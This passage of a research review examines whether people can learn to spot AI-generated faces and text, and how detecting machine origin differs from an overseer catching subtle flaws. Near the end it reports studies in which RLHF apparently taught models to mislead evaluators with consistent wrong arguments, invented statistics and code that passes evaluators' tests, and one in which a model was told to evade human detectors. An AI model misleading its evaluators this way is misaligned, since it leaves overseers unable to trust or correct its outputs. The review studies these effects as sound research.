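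However, that estimate depends on four StyleGAN2 faces before the training and four after it. A lesson on flaws can look excellent or useless depending on whether the four faces happen to have those flaws, and the researchers warn against drawing firm conclusions from so few images.

### When one face in ten is fake

Half of the faces in the experiment were fake, but in most places where people look at faces, the share is probably much lower. Suppose that one face in ten is fake and that people keep the rates they had in the experiment. In reality they may answer differently when fakes are rare, which the researchers suggest testing. Out of 1,000 faces, the results would be:

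| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught, out of 100 | 57 | 79 |
| Real faces called fake, out of 900 | 199 | 332 |
| Chance that a face called fake is fake | 22% | 19% |
| Chance that a face called real is fake | 5.8% | 3.5% |
| Correct overall | 76% | 65% |

The training raised accuracy by almost four points on the balanced test, but here it lowers accuracy by eleven. More than three-quarters of accusations were already wrong before training, and that share rises slightly afterward.

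The training may still be worthwhile, because the two kinds of error are rarely equally harmful. The trained judge catches 22 more fakes but wrongly accuses 133 more real people, about six for each extra fake caught. So the training is worthwhile if missing a fake does more than six times as much harm as a false accusation. If only one face in a hundred is fake, missing a fake must do about 66 times as much harm. If both errors are equally harmful, more than 40% of the faces must be fake for the training to do more good than harm.

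A bank clerk who checks photographs on loan applications might easily meet the first of these conditions. A false alarm leads to a phone call, while a miss may lose the bank the whole loan. A false alarm does much more damage when a moderator deletes accounts on sight or a teacher reports students for cheating.

But people can become more suspicious without a lesson. The bank could tell its clerks to refer any doubtful face to a colleague. A fair comparison is therefore with untrained judges who raise as many false alarms as the trained ones. By the same estimate as before, those untrained judges would catch about 68% of the fakes, compared with 79% for the trained group. The lesson would then account for about half of the rise in hits, if the result for the StyleGAN2 faces holds up.

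### The same dispute over misinformation games

Researchers who teach people to spot false news have argued about this problem for several years. Their best-known tool is *Bad News*, a free online game that takes about 15 minutes. Players spread misinformation themselves and so learn six common tricks, such as impersonating people and inventing conspiracies. In theory, a small dose of these tricks protects people as a vaccine would. Studies of the game ask people to rate the reliability of headlines from 1 to 7 before and after playing.

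In one such experiment, reported in *Good News about Bad News*, Basol and colleagues (2020) found that players lowered their ratings of false headlines by 0.6 standard deviations. They also collected ratings of true headlines but did not report them. In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalyzed the data from this paper and four others, including one on *Go Viral!*, a shorter game about COVID-19.

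They measured discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true headline above a randomly chosen false one, counting a tie as half. An AUC of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination. Unlike d′, AUC doesn't depend on bell curves of equal width. Their measure of leaning runs from −1 to 1, and positive values mean a leaning towards "false", which is the opposite of the sign convention for c.

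| Experiment | Game played | People | AUC before → after | Leaning before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, 2020 | *Bad News* | 96 | 0.73 → 0.75 | 0.07 → 0.24 |
| | Unrelated game | 102 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.03 → 0.07 |
| *Bad News*, 2021, first | *Bad News* | 58 | 0.88 → 0.88 | −0.16 → 0.14 |
| | Tetris | 60 | 0.87 → 0.86 | −0.21 → −0.14 |
| *Bad News*, 2021, second | *Bad News* | 54 | 0.74 → 0.77 | 0.05 → 0.20 |
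| | Tetris | 56 | 0.71 → 0.71 | −0.01 → 0.03 |
| *Go Viral!*, 2021 | *Go Viral!* | 151 | 0.86 → 0.89 | 0.05 → 0.21 |
| | Tetris | 235 | 0.84 → 0.86 | 0.08 → 0.11 |

In all four experiments, players of the misinformation games became clearly more inclined to call headlines false. Discrimination rose reliably only in the last experiment, where it also rose for the Tetris players. In both groups the gain appeared a week later, on a new set of headlines that may have been easier. In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023) describe four student teams who repeated the 2020 experiment with more true items. Playing lowered belief in true tweets as much, or almost as much, as in false ones.

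A wider gap between the average ratings of true and false headlines doesn't prove that players discriminate better. A player might give every true headline a 7 and every false one a 5 before the game, then a 6 and a 3 after it. The gap has grown from two points to three, but the player ranked every true headline above every false one both times. Something like this may have happened in *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, which reports that players became better at telling manipulative items from others. For that paper's first experiment, with 1,216 people, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, list practically no change in discrimination (0.02 standard deviations) and a substantial rise in suspicion (0.37).

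The clearest exception was an Indian study of 1,002 people, in which discrimination improved by 0.45 standard deviations. Everyone saw the same two sets of headlines in the same order, one before the game and one after, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the study with 150 Indian participants and reversed the order of the sets for half of them. They found no reliable change in discrimination or suspicion. However, each person rated only two true headlines per test, so the measure was noisy, and the sample was too small to detect a slight gain.

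The opposing view, that training improves discrimination, has more data behind it. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that both games and videos consistently improve discrimination. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, quotes their conclusion that this happens "without inducing response bias". Both sides have earlier work to defend, since one member of this team co-wrote the first evaluation of *Bad News* and Higham co-wrote the critiques.

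The two positions differ less than they seem to. Excluding the Indian study, the reliable gains in discrimination among the experiments that Seabrooke and colleagues list range from 0.06 to 0.19 standard deviations. Experiments with fifty people per group would usually fail to detect effects of that size, but a pooled analysis of 37,000 people could detect them. Given the table above, the claim about bias is harder to accept for *Bad News*, though it may well be true of videos and other games.

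Adding practice on true and false items to a misinformation game seems to limit the rise in suspicion. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, by Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2,558 people played *Bad News* with or without feedback exercises afterwards. Suspicion rose by 0.35 standard deviations after the game alone and by 0.16 with the exercises. Discrimination improved reliably only with the exercises, and then by a tiny 0.06. In *Effects of inductive learning and gamification on news veracity discernment*, by Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke (2023), people whose only training was sorting true from fake news with feedback ended up no better at it than people who had no training.

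### Lessons in spotting liars

Research on lie detection has a longer history, and its results are more encouraging. Untrained people tend to believe what they hear. Across the 206 studies reviewed in Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), people correctly judged about 61% of true statements but only 48% of lies. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 studies that compared trained people with a control group. Training raised overall accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations. The gain was 0.42 for lies and 0.06 for true statements, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

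Training improved discrimination: people got better at identifying lies and, on average, did not believe fewer true statements, as they would have if they had only become more suspicious. However, only 11 of the 30 studies reported lies and truths separately, and the average for truths combines opposite results. Trained people did reliably better on true statements in six of the studies and reliably worse in three.

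The effect of training seems to depend largely on what trainees learned to look for. Lessons on the signs of lying raised accuracy on lies by 0.55 standard deviations but did not change accuracy on truths. Lessons on the signs of truthfulness, such as rich detail, raised accuracy on truths by 0.78 and on lies by a barely reliable 0.25. These figures come from only six and four studies, respectively, and all the lessons on truthfulness also taught people to focus on the words of a statement, which tend to be better evidence than gestures or tone of voice.

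Hauch and colleagues also describe experiments by Masip and colleagues (2009) in which some people learned "signs of lying" and others learned "signs of truthfulness". None of the signs was useful, but the first group called more statements lies and the second called more of them true. A lesson on generated faces might therefore produce fewer false alarms if it also taught the signs of a real photograph. DISCERN-AI, which lowered false alarms, did teach such signs, but they were only one part of the programme.

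### Which gains on generated media hold up

All the training below showed people one item at a time, so they could have caught more machine-generated items simply by becoming more inclined to answer "machine-generated". Changes are in percentage points, except for d′, which is again calculated from group averages.

| Lesson | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, examples | +14 | +4 | +0.3 |
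| Clark and colleagues, comparison | +14 | +10 | +0.1 |
| Bray and colleagues, labelled generated faces | +10 | +9 | 0.0 |
| Bray and colleagues, ten signs | +10 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Bray and colleagues, ten signs with reminders | +17 | +8 | +0.2 |
| Geissler and colleagues, hints with images | +13 | +4 | +0.2 |
| Rehman and colleagues | +22 | +15 | +0.2 |

The lesson by Rehman and colleagues raised hits more than any other in the table, and more than twice as much as the plain list of ten signs, but the two lessons improved d′ about equally. In five of the seven lessons, d′ rose by 0.2 or 0.3, which would add roughly three to six percentage points of accuracy for an unbiased judge on a balanced test. Several of these gains could be due to chance, but their similarity suggests that short lessons on signs do improve discrimination a little, and that the large differences in hits mostly reflect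 how suspicious each lesson made people. The other two lessons produced almost no gain in d′, so they should count as having raised suspicion and little else.

The Czech readers who got feedback and Dawel and colleagues' trainees made larger gains. Both groups chose between items shown together, so becoming more suspicious could not have raised their scores. Gray and colleagues' super-recognisers also did better on pairs after training, and DISCERN-AI raised hits while lowering false alarms, so those gains also reflect better discrimination. The gains in the game Real or Fake Text are harder to classify, because players may have become slower to attribute text to a machine, which would be a shift in bias towards answering "human".

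However, a test with pairs cannot measure how readily people will call a single item machine-generated. A teacher with the Czech readers' training would still have to decide how much suspicion justifies accusing a student over one essay.

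## Long experience, new generators and retention

Some people who regularly use language models for writing and editing at work can tell machine-written articles from human ones almost perfectly, without any training in detection. Their results raise the question of whether this skill comes from practice or talent, and whether it remains when the generator changes.

### Five freelancers and 300 articles

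Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired freelancers to judge nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half the articles came from eight American publications, including National Geographic and the New York Times. A language model wrote the other half, using the title and subtitle of each published article. The judges read one article at a time, highlighted the passages that influenced them and wrote a paragraph explaining each verdict. They judged about 8 to 12 articles an hour, and nobody told them which answers were right.

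Five people with varied backgrounds judged the first 60 articles, half of them written by GPT-4o. Four of the five did little better than chance. On average they correctly identified 56.7% of the machine-written articles but mislabeled about 52% of the human ones as machine-written (a d′ of about 0.1), yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The fifth, who edited machine-written text every day, was nearly always right.

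To find more people like the fifth, the researchers then recruited ten freelancers who often used language models, had edited the models' output and had worked as writers or editors. These ten first judged five hard articles, each of which at most two of the original five people had got right. Five recruits got at least four right and went on to the rest of the 60 articles, where four of them reached the 90% pass mark.

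These four and the editor from the first group then judged four more sets of 60 articles. One set used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another used articles that GPT-4o had written and then paraphrased sentence by sentence. The last two used o1-pro, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering and was released during the study. For the final set, the researchers paid the five judges to list the signs they looked for, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and told o1-pro to write articles that would escape detection by a reader who followed it.

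| Judge | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 (3) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 97 (7) | 90 (23) |
| 2 | 97 (0) | 80 (30) | 87 (10) | 90 (10) | 87 (10) |
| 3 | 87 (7) | 100 (0) | 93 (0) | 17 (0) | 0 (3) |
| 4 | 90 (7) | 97 (13) | 100 (10) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) |
| 5 | 93 (0) | 93 (7) | 93 (0) | 93 (0) | 93 (0) |
| Majority of the five | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 97 (0) | 100 (0) |

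(Each cell gives the hit rate and, in brackets, the false-alarm rate, both in per cent.)

The majority misjudged only one of the 300 articles, a piece by o1-pro. Of the automatic detectors Russell and colleagues tried, only Pangram, a commercial program, came close to that accuracy.

But the majority scored much better than a typical member. On the 240 articles that played no part in selecting them, the five judges averaged about 90% accuracy, with individual scores from 76% to 97%. If five judges are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority will be right about 99% of the time. Pooling works only when the individuals beat chance. In the super-recogniser study Dolan describes, combining eight super-recognisers' answers raised accuracy considerably, but combining the answers of ordinary participants, who were close to 50%, did not. A teacher who reads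 an essay alone does not get this benefit, and may resemble judge 2, who called 30% of the human articles in one set machine-written.

### The signs they named

The five judges mentioned vocabulary in about 53% of their explanations. They had learned which words the models overused, such as "crucial", "vibrant" and "testament". The four weaker judges from the first group suspected any unusual or fancy word. They also took a neutral tone as a sign of a machine and correct grammar as a sign of a human author. The frequent users knew that professional journalists make more grammatical mistakes than the models do.

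The judges cited sentence structure in 36% of their explanations, noting constructions like "not only ... but also" and examples that always came in threes. They cited grammar and punctuation in roughly a quarter, and a similar share covered originality, meaning whether an article contained anything surprising or funny. They cited quotations in 22%. The experts quoted in machine-written articles tended to speak in the same formal voice as the article itself.

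The five judges didn't all rely on the same signs. Only judge 1 noticed that the models kept inventing people with the same names, although 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude articles contained an Emily or a Sarah. Judge 4 paid more attention to how an article flowed and how specific its details were, and judge 5 to whether the quotations sounded like speech. This variety probably helped the majority vote, because judges who look for different things are less likely to make the same mistake.

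### Practice or selection

The obvious explanation is that people learn by using language models. Anyone who asks a model for a draft knows the draft is machine-written, so it serves as a labelled example, and editing it makes them read it closely. People can only know that the word "testament" is suspicious if they have seen a lot of machine text or heard about the word from someone who has.

But Russell and colleagues also selected their judges for accuracy. All ten recruits used language models often and had edited machine text, but only four passed a five-article trial, so frequent use doesn't reliably produce this level of skill. A person who guessed would pass the trial 19% of the time, and a person with an 80% chance of getting each article right would fail it 26% of the time, so some of those who failed may have been quite good. Luck cannot explain the success of those who passed,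 because most of them went on to do well on four new sets of articles.

Of the four weaker judges, one used ChatGPT and other models every day but worked in finance and did not use them for writing. Two others wrote for a living but had rarely or never used a language model. These three cases are consistent with the idea that detection takes both heavy use of language models and writing experience, but three people are too few to establish it.

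Milička and colleagues found that how often their Czech judges worked with AI did not predict their accuracy. This is evidence against the claim that using AI teaches people to detect its output, but it is weaker evidence against the narrower claim about editing. The researchers asked about any work with AI, and a student who uses a model to fix computer code or summarise lectures learns little about its prose. The judges also saw only about 100 words at a time, and a passage that short may contain none of the characteristic phrases that a frequent user would recognise in a full article.

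People most likely need to work closely with machine prose to develop this kind of skill, and even then probably only some do. To find out how many, researchers could test a group of editors before they began using language models and again several months later, and include everyone in the results. The study by Russell and colleagues was designed to find the upper limit of human performance, so it doesn't show how a typical frequent user would score.

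### Stable differences in judging faces

People also differ in how well they detect generated faces, and these differences do not seem to come from experience. In *Domain-general object recognition predicts human ability to tell real from AI-generated faces*, Chow, McGugin and Gauthier (2025) showed 250 people 75 pairs of faces, each pair for about a second and a half, and asked which face was real. The generated faces came from StyleGAN. A hundred of the participants took the test again a week later, without having been told which answers were right. Their two scores correlated at 0.70, or 0.88 after correction for the test's imprecision, so people who did well the first time mostly did well the second time.

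The researchers then tried to predict these scores from other abilities. They used latent-variable modelling, which treats an ability as what several tests of it have in common, so the quirks of any one test matter less. They measured general object recognition, the ability to tell apart similar things of the same kind, by having participants memorise and match invented objects they could not have seen before. They also measured face recognition and, in a second experiment with another 250 people, general intelligence.

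General object recognition was the only ability that predicted detection once the models accounted for the overlap between abilities. Face recognition did not improve the prediction, even though the task was about faces. This may help explain why super-recognisers have only a modest advantage. James Dunn, who led the study that Dolan reports, said that some of its best detectors were not super-recognisers. Self-reported experience with AI had practically no correlation with the scores (−0.03).

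Object recognition explained only 14% to 23% of the variation between people after correcting for measurement error. Without that correction, the correlation between the two sets of test scores was about 0.2. An object recognition test would therefore be a poor way to choose individual moderators or border guards.

Chow and colleagues did not train anyone, so their results do not show whether people with good object recognition would gain more from training. They cite earlier work in which such people were quicker to learn to identify cancerous blood cells, which makes this plausible. To check whether their time limit had distorted the results, they tested 51 new participants with unlimited time. These participants averaged 73%, compared with 65% under the limit, but the same pairs were hardest.

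### New items and new genres

A trained skill can carry over to new items from the same source, new genres, new generators, and a later date. The evidence is strongest for new items, since most training studies test people on texts or images not used in the lesson. For example, Dawel and colleagues' trainees had never seen the test faces before.

In a recent study using more varied images, *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) tested 32 US government analysts. The analysts judged 40 images of people, alone or in groups, before a half-hour talk illustrated with 50 generated images and seven photographs, and 40 more afterwards. Half the analysts saw the two sets in the reverse order. The generated images came from Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion, and only five of the test images had appeared in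 the talk.

Kamali and colleagues report that accuracy rose by 9 percentage points, and that the gain came from a 14-point improvement on photographs. Both figures come from a mistaken analysis, which subtracts one group's change in score from the other's. Both groups had the training, so its effect cancels out, leaving twice the difference in difficulty between the two sets of images.

The effect of the training is the average of the two groups' changes. By the published coefficients, accuracy rose five or six points, from about 70% to 76%. Hits rose from about 78% to 86%, and false alarms fell from about 36% to 33%. These rates agree with the researchers' separate finding that d′ rose by 0.36, a measure that does not have the same problem. The training therefore carried over to new images, with a slightly larger gain than most short lessons on signs have produced, but it mainly helped analysts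 catch generated images.

There is much less evidence about new genres. None of the main training studies described so far trained people on one genre and tested them on another. Clark and colleagues gave each group of judges a lesson on the same genre as its test, and Dugan and colleagues let players change genre but did not set out to measure what carried over. Russell and colleagues say that they can't make claims about scientific papers or social media posts. Many of the signs their judges relied on would be missing or uninformative in those genres. A lab report, for example, has no quotations that could sound false, and its structure is normally formulaic even when a person writes it.

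### New generators

The most direct test of transfer between generators would train people on one and test them on another. Among the training studies, Geissler and colleagues came closest. They made most of their example images with OpenAI's DALL-E 3, while the test images came from DALL-E 3, Midjourney and news reports about fakes that had spread online. Hints with examples raised hits by 13 points on this mixture. Some of the skill may have carried over to other generators, but the overall gain could also come from a large improvement on DALL-E 3 images and little on the rest. Rehman and colleagues' trainees did improve unevenly, gaining far more on StyleGAN2 faces than on diffusion faces.

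For text, the frequent users give better evidence, although they learned at work rather than in an experiment. All five had used ChatGPT, but only one had used Claude. Of the other four, three caught at least 97% of Claude's articles. The fourth, judge 2, caught fewer, having relied more than the others on particular words without knowing which ones Claude used often. Four of the five could also detect text from o1-pro, a model that none of them could have known well.

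These results are encouraging for transfer between models released within about a year of one another. They are weaker evidence for transfer across larger changes in models, and the systems used in the training studies are now old.

| Training study | Published | Generator | Generator released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | 2021 | GPT-3 | 2020 |
| Nightingale and Farid | 2022 | StyleGAN2 | 2020 |
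| Bray and colleagues | 2022 | StyleGAN2 | 2020 |
| Dugan and colleagues | 2022 | Mainly GPT-2 | 2019 |
| Gray and colleagues | 2025 | StyleGAN3 | 2021 |
| Milička and colleagues | 2025 | GPT-4o | 2024 |
| Geissler and colleagues | 2025 | DALL-E 3, Midjourney and others | 2023 (DALL-E 3) |
| Dawel and colleagues | 2026 | StyleGAN3 | 2021 |
| DISCERN-AI | 2026 | StyleGAN2 | 2020 |
| Kamali and colleagues | 2026 | Midjourney, Firefly, Stable Diffusion | Versions from 2024 or earlier |

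Two of the most promising programmes for faces, DISCERN-AI and Dawel and colleagues' training, used generators that were five or six years old when the results came out. GPT-4o, the newest language model in the table, is more than two years old as of late 2026, and OpenAI has replaced it several times.

Part of the delay is the time research takes, but researchers also have a reason to prefer older generators. Chow and colleagues deliberately chose an early one because they expected people to do so badly with newer faces that the test could not measure differences between individuals. They do not claim that their findings hold for current generators. If other researchers also choose older generators for this reason, published scores will tend to overstate how well people judge the images they actually encounter.

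Automatic detectors can fail on images from generators they weren't trained on. According to *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025), a survey of these detectors, simple ones are nearly perfect on the generator they were trained on, but those trained on faces and scenes from networks like StyleGAN often miss diffusion images. Retraining them on diffusion images doesn't make them reliable across all diffusion generators either. *Where Detectors Fail* (Cao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) still treats this problem as unsolved. People may do better because they can't see the faint pixel patterns that detectors often use, and so can't come to depend on them. But someone who has practised on a single generator could come to depend on visible features that other generators don't produce.

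### Two weeks and twenty days

Only two of these programmes have tested people again after a delay, and their results differ. *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* reports that people who took the shortened version of *DISCERN-AI* still scored above chance after 20 days. The University of Southampton describes the follow-up as a surprise test, so trainees had no reason to revise for it. Their scores could still have fallen a good deal since the day of the training while remaining above chance.

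Geissler and colleagues retested people after two weeks. Those who had seen hints with example images caught 68% of generated images, while those who had no lesson caught 64%. The advantage had shrunk from 13 points to about five and was no longer statistically reliable. About 30% of participants had dropped out by then. A rough calculation suggests the remaining advantage could plausibly be anywhere from zero to ten points, so the effect may have disappeared completely or more than half of it may have lasted.

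The difference may come from what people had to remember. *DISCERN-AI* mainly reversed a few beliefs, such as that a well-proportioned face is probably real, and a person who has learned that a belief is false may not need to remember much else. A list of hints about fingers, shadows and reflections is easier to forget. This is only a guess, because the two studies also used different images and standards of success. Both follow-ups lasted less than a month, but people would need the skill for years.

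### Signs that last and signs that expire

A sign is more likely to last if it comes from the way generators learn, as the typical look of generated faces seems to. In the study that Dolan describes, programs trained to recognise faces also placed generated faces closer to the average than photographed ones. Developers cannot remove this tendency as easily as they can fix a single flaw, such as a badly rendered tooth. The tendency isn't universal, though, as Adobe Firefly's more distinctive faces show.

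Language models may have a similar lasting weakness in their tendency to produce safe, predictable prose. Attempts to disguise articles in Russell and colleagues' study give this idea some support. When o1-pro followed the guidebook, it used a wider range of names, often those of real people, but it added titles such as "Dr." and "Prof." much more often than journalists do. Paraphrasing also backfired. Vocabulary featured in 88% of correct explanations for paraphrased articles, compared with 70% for the originals, probably because GPT-4o added more of its characteristic words as it rewrote each sentence.

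Rendering errors and favourite words are less dependable, because developers can find them as easily as judges can. Invented names such as Emily and Sarah had already become less useful as clues with o1-pro, which tended to use real names even without the guidebook. Signs of a human author can also stop working suddenly. Judge 3 took contractions, slang and words like "just" and "actually" as signs of a person. This did no harm with GPT-4o and Claude, but o1-pro wrote informally, and the judge's hit rate fell from at least 87% to 17%. It fell to zero when o1-pro was also instructed to evade detection.

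Relying on several signs limits the damage when a new generator removes some of them. The imaginary judge described earlier scores about 73% by combining six equally useful, unrelated signs. If two of the signs disappear and the judge keeps using all six, the score falls to about 66%. If the judge realises which two have gone and ignores them, the score falls only to 69%. A judge who relied on a single sign would fall from 60% to chance if that sign disappeared.

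However, judges can't adjust unless they find out that a sign has stopped working, and they rarely learn this from ordinary use. The five frequent users were somewhat less confident about o1-pro's articles on average, which suggests that some of them sensed the difficulty, but judge 3 still did poorly. With a short round of correctness feedback on each new model, judges would have noticed the problem within a few articles.

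## How detecting machine origin differs from detecting a flaw

The people who judged texts and faces had to say whether each one was machine-generated. An overseer, a person who decides whether an AI system's output is acceptable, usually knows that already and needs to find out whether the output contains a mistake. The hardest mistakes to catch are subtle flaws, which a competent reader paying ordinary attention is likely to miss.

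Both tasks are scored the same way. When the target is a flaw, a hit means the reader rejects a flawed output, and a false alarm means the reader rejects a sound one.

### Two proofs by the same model

Suppose a language model writes two proofs that, for any whole number n, if 6 divides n² then 6 divides n.

- **Proof A.** 6 divides n², so 2 and 3 also divide n². A prime number that divides a product must divide one of its factors, so 2 and 3 both divide n. They have no common factor, so 6 divides n.
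- **Proof B.** 6 divides n², which is the product n × n. A number that divides a product must divide one of its factors. Both factors are n, so 6 divides n.

Proof A is valid and Proof B is not. The rule in B's second sentence holds for prime numbers but not for 6, which divides 2 × 3 without dividing either 2 or 3. The same argument would show that 4 divides n whenever 4 divides n², which is false when n is 2. Testing values of n would not expose the mistake, because the conclusion about 6 is true.

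Proofs A and B have the same tone and the same kind of sentences. A reader who always recognizes the model's prose will correctly say that the model wrote both, but will have no reason to prefer either. A reader who relies only on signs of origin will therefore score 50% on a test made of such pairs, however high their d′ for origin. To do better, the reader has to know or work out that the rule about products requires a prime.

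A model could write differently when it goes wrong, perhaps with vaguer wording around the weak step. Practice at telling the model's proofs from human ones would not teach people to use this helpful sign of a flaw, because the model's flawed and sound proofs would both be labeled "machine".

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe an experiment at OpenAI similar to this case. For each of a set of hard problems, they sampled many programs from one model until they had one that passed the tests and one that failed. Experienced programmers then had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed, without running either. Their accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder. Reading another model's criticisms of both programs did not reliably change their accuracy.

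### Flawed texts by people

If a student had written Proof B, someone skilled at detecting machine-generated text would correctly call it human, but the proof would still be wrong. A flaw can also be evidence of a human author, as grammatical errors were in the profiles that Jakesch and colleagues collected.

A test that separates detecting machine origin from detecting flaws needs equal numbers of sound human texts, flawed human texts, sound machine texts and flawed machine texts. A reader who identifies origin perfectly, and judges every machine text flawed and every human text sound, will score 50% at finding flaws, because they will be wrong about the sound machine texts and the flawed human ones.

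Knowing the origin of a report does help in finding flaws when one source makes more mistakes than the other. Suppose 50 of 100 reports are human and 50 are machine-made, and 10% of the human reports and 30% of the machine's contain an error. Rejecting all the machine's reports catches 15 of the 20 flawed ones and wrongly rejects 35 of the 80 sound ones, for a d′ of about 0.8. But if all the reports come from the machine, the same rule rejects everything, and its d′ is zero.

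People do confuse whether something is machine-made with whether it is flawed. In *Interrupting the Chain*, they recognised machine-written news as such more often when it was false than when it was true.

### When blunders gave the machine away

A few years ago, looking for mistakes was a fairly reasonable way to identify machine-generated text, because language models often made telltale ones. The fullest record of those mistakes is in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* by Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021). They took the opening sentences of news articles and had four language models, ranging from a small version of GPT-2 to GPT-3, continue each with a paragraph. Readers from Mechanical Turk marked everything that seemed wrong in these paragraphs and in the real continuations, without knowing which was which. The readers had first completed paid training on ten kinds of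 problem and scored at least 90 out of 100 on its test. Ten readers marked each of about 1,300 paragraphs, making more than 41,000 marks in total.

The machine texts contained many errors, such as a reference to "Japanese Prime Minister Justin Trudeau". Factual errors, breaches of common sense and incoherence were less common in text from larger models, and least common in human text. But the smallest model contradicted itself least, probably because its writing was so incoherent that it rarely made a clear claim to contradict.

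The number of errors readers marked also depended on how the program selected each next word. When GPT-3 was set to always select the most likely word, readers marked more errors than in text from a larger version of GPT-2. When the researchers added a penalty for repeating words, readers marked about as few errors in GPT-3's text as in human articles. Changing the settings therefore removed many of the errors that might have shown that a machine wrote the text.

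Readers marked a similar number of errors in GPT-3's best text and in human text, but the two were not equally accurate. One of the researchers checked 160 of the marks and estimated that 48% of those on GPT-3's text pointed to real problems, compared with 9% of those on human text. By that estimate, GPT-3's text had roughly five times as many real errors. False alarms hid the difference because readers who were asked to find errors marked them even in good prose.

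They also missed many. The table compares each reader's marks with the combined marks of the nine others who read the same paragraph, counted in words.

| Kind of problem | Share of the reader's marks that someone else shared | Share of the others' marks that the reader also made |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 88% | 35% |
| Straying from the opening sentence | 88% | 31% |
| Incoherence | 69% | 15% |
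| Wrong arithmetic | 72% | 14% |
| Self-contradiction | 51% | 9% |
| Grammar and usage | 30% | 4% |
| Factual errors | 22% | 3% |
| Breaches of common sense | 17% | 2% |

The right-hand column understates the readers' skill, because some of the other readers' marks are mistaken. Even so, readers agreed much more about repetition, which is visible on the page, than about facts and common sense, which they had to check against what they knew.

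### From errors to style

Judges who are good at detecting origin now seem to rely mainly on style. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of survey respondents who paste in machine-written answers, says that people have recognised such text by its favoured words, punctuation and distinctive style. The frequent users whom Russell and colleagues tested also cited vocabulary and sentence structure most often. An article can have such features, such as overusing "crucial" or grouping things in threes, and still contain no false statements.

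In Real or Fake Text, by contrast, the players who did best noticed contradictions, irrelevance or breaches of common sense, mostly in GPT-2 text. This suggests the useful signs of machine origin have shifted from errors to style. The evidence is indirect, since nobody has given the same judges old and new texts and compared their reasons. Untrained judges already relied heavily on form in 2021, when Clark and colleagues asked them about GPT-3, so the change is probably in which signs work rather than in which ones people look for first.

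If so, practice at detecting machine origin taught people more about flaws in 2021 than it does now. Players who learned to catch GPT-2 by its contradictions were also learning to find contradictions, whereas recognising a newer model by the adjectives it overuses teaches them nothing about whether its claims are true.

### Evaluators and convincing wrong answers

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second program learns to predict the ratings, and the developers adjust the model until its outputs get high predicted ratings. If raters overlook some errors, this training could favour outputs whose errors are hard to see.

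Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models that are now well out of date. One answered questions about stories of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could consult the story. The other model wrote programs. Ten students who knew the programming language well had ten minutes to judge each program, and could write and run their own tests.

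One version of the question-answering model's training rewarded arguments that people had found convincing on similar questions, and the other rewarded the kind of answer that users of a public chatbot website prefer. For programs, the researchers used passing the two simplest tests as a stand-in for human approval.

| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong, before → after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before → after |
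|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Questions, general preferences | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

(Wen and colleagues call an accepted wrong output a "false positive". In the terms used for detecting flaws, it is a miss.)

Evaluators approved more outputs after the training, although the outputs were barely more often correct. In the first row, they were then wrong more often than someone guessing between the two answers. Like the judges of StyleGAN2 faces, they had probably misread a real feature, taking a persuasive argument as a sign of a correct answer.

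The training removed the most obvious mistakes. Before it, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards its wrong arguments were consistent, and it backed them with invented statistics that evaluators found convincing. The faulty programs written by its counterpart had often failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training some passed every test. They also became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on testing. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort does not explain the result. The readers of stories, however, had very little time, since 5,000 tokens take about a quarter of an hour to read at a normal pace.

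The experiment has a serious weakness. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined its code and found that the program giving the rewards was never given the stories, and that the model under training was given only the first part of each, usually about a tenth. They estimate that this excerpt lacked the information needed to answer at least 86% of the questions, so training could make the model's answers more convincing but hardly more accurate. When they supplied full stories, used a newer model and had it reason before answering, training on general preferences raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%.

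Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that they had limited the information deliberately, to reflect realistic human evaluation, but did not mention this in their paper. Chandna and colleagues found that the setup also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they did not repeat the tests with people or rerun the other two conditions. The figures in the table are therefore still evidence of how hurried evaluators cope with consistent wrong arguments, but poor evidence that ordinary training on human approval produces such arguments.

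### Reviewing code with and without a critic

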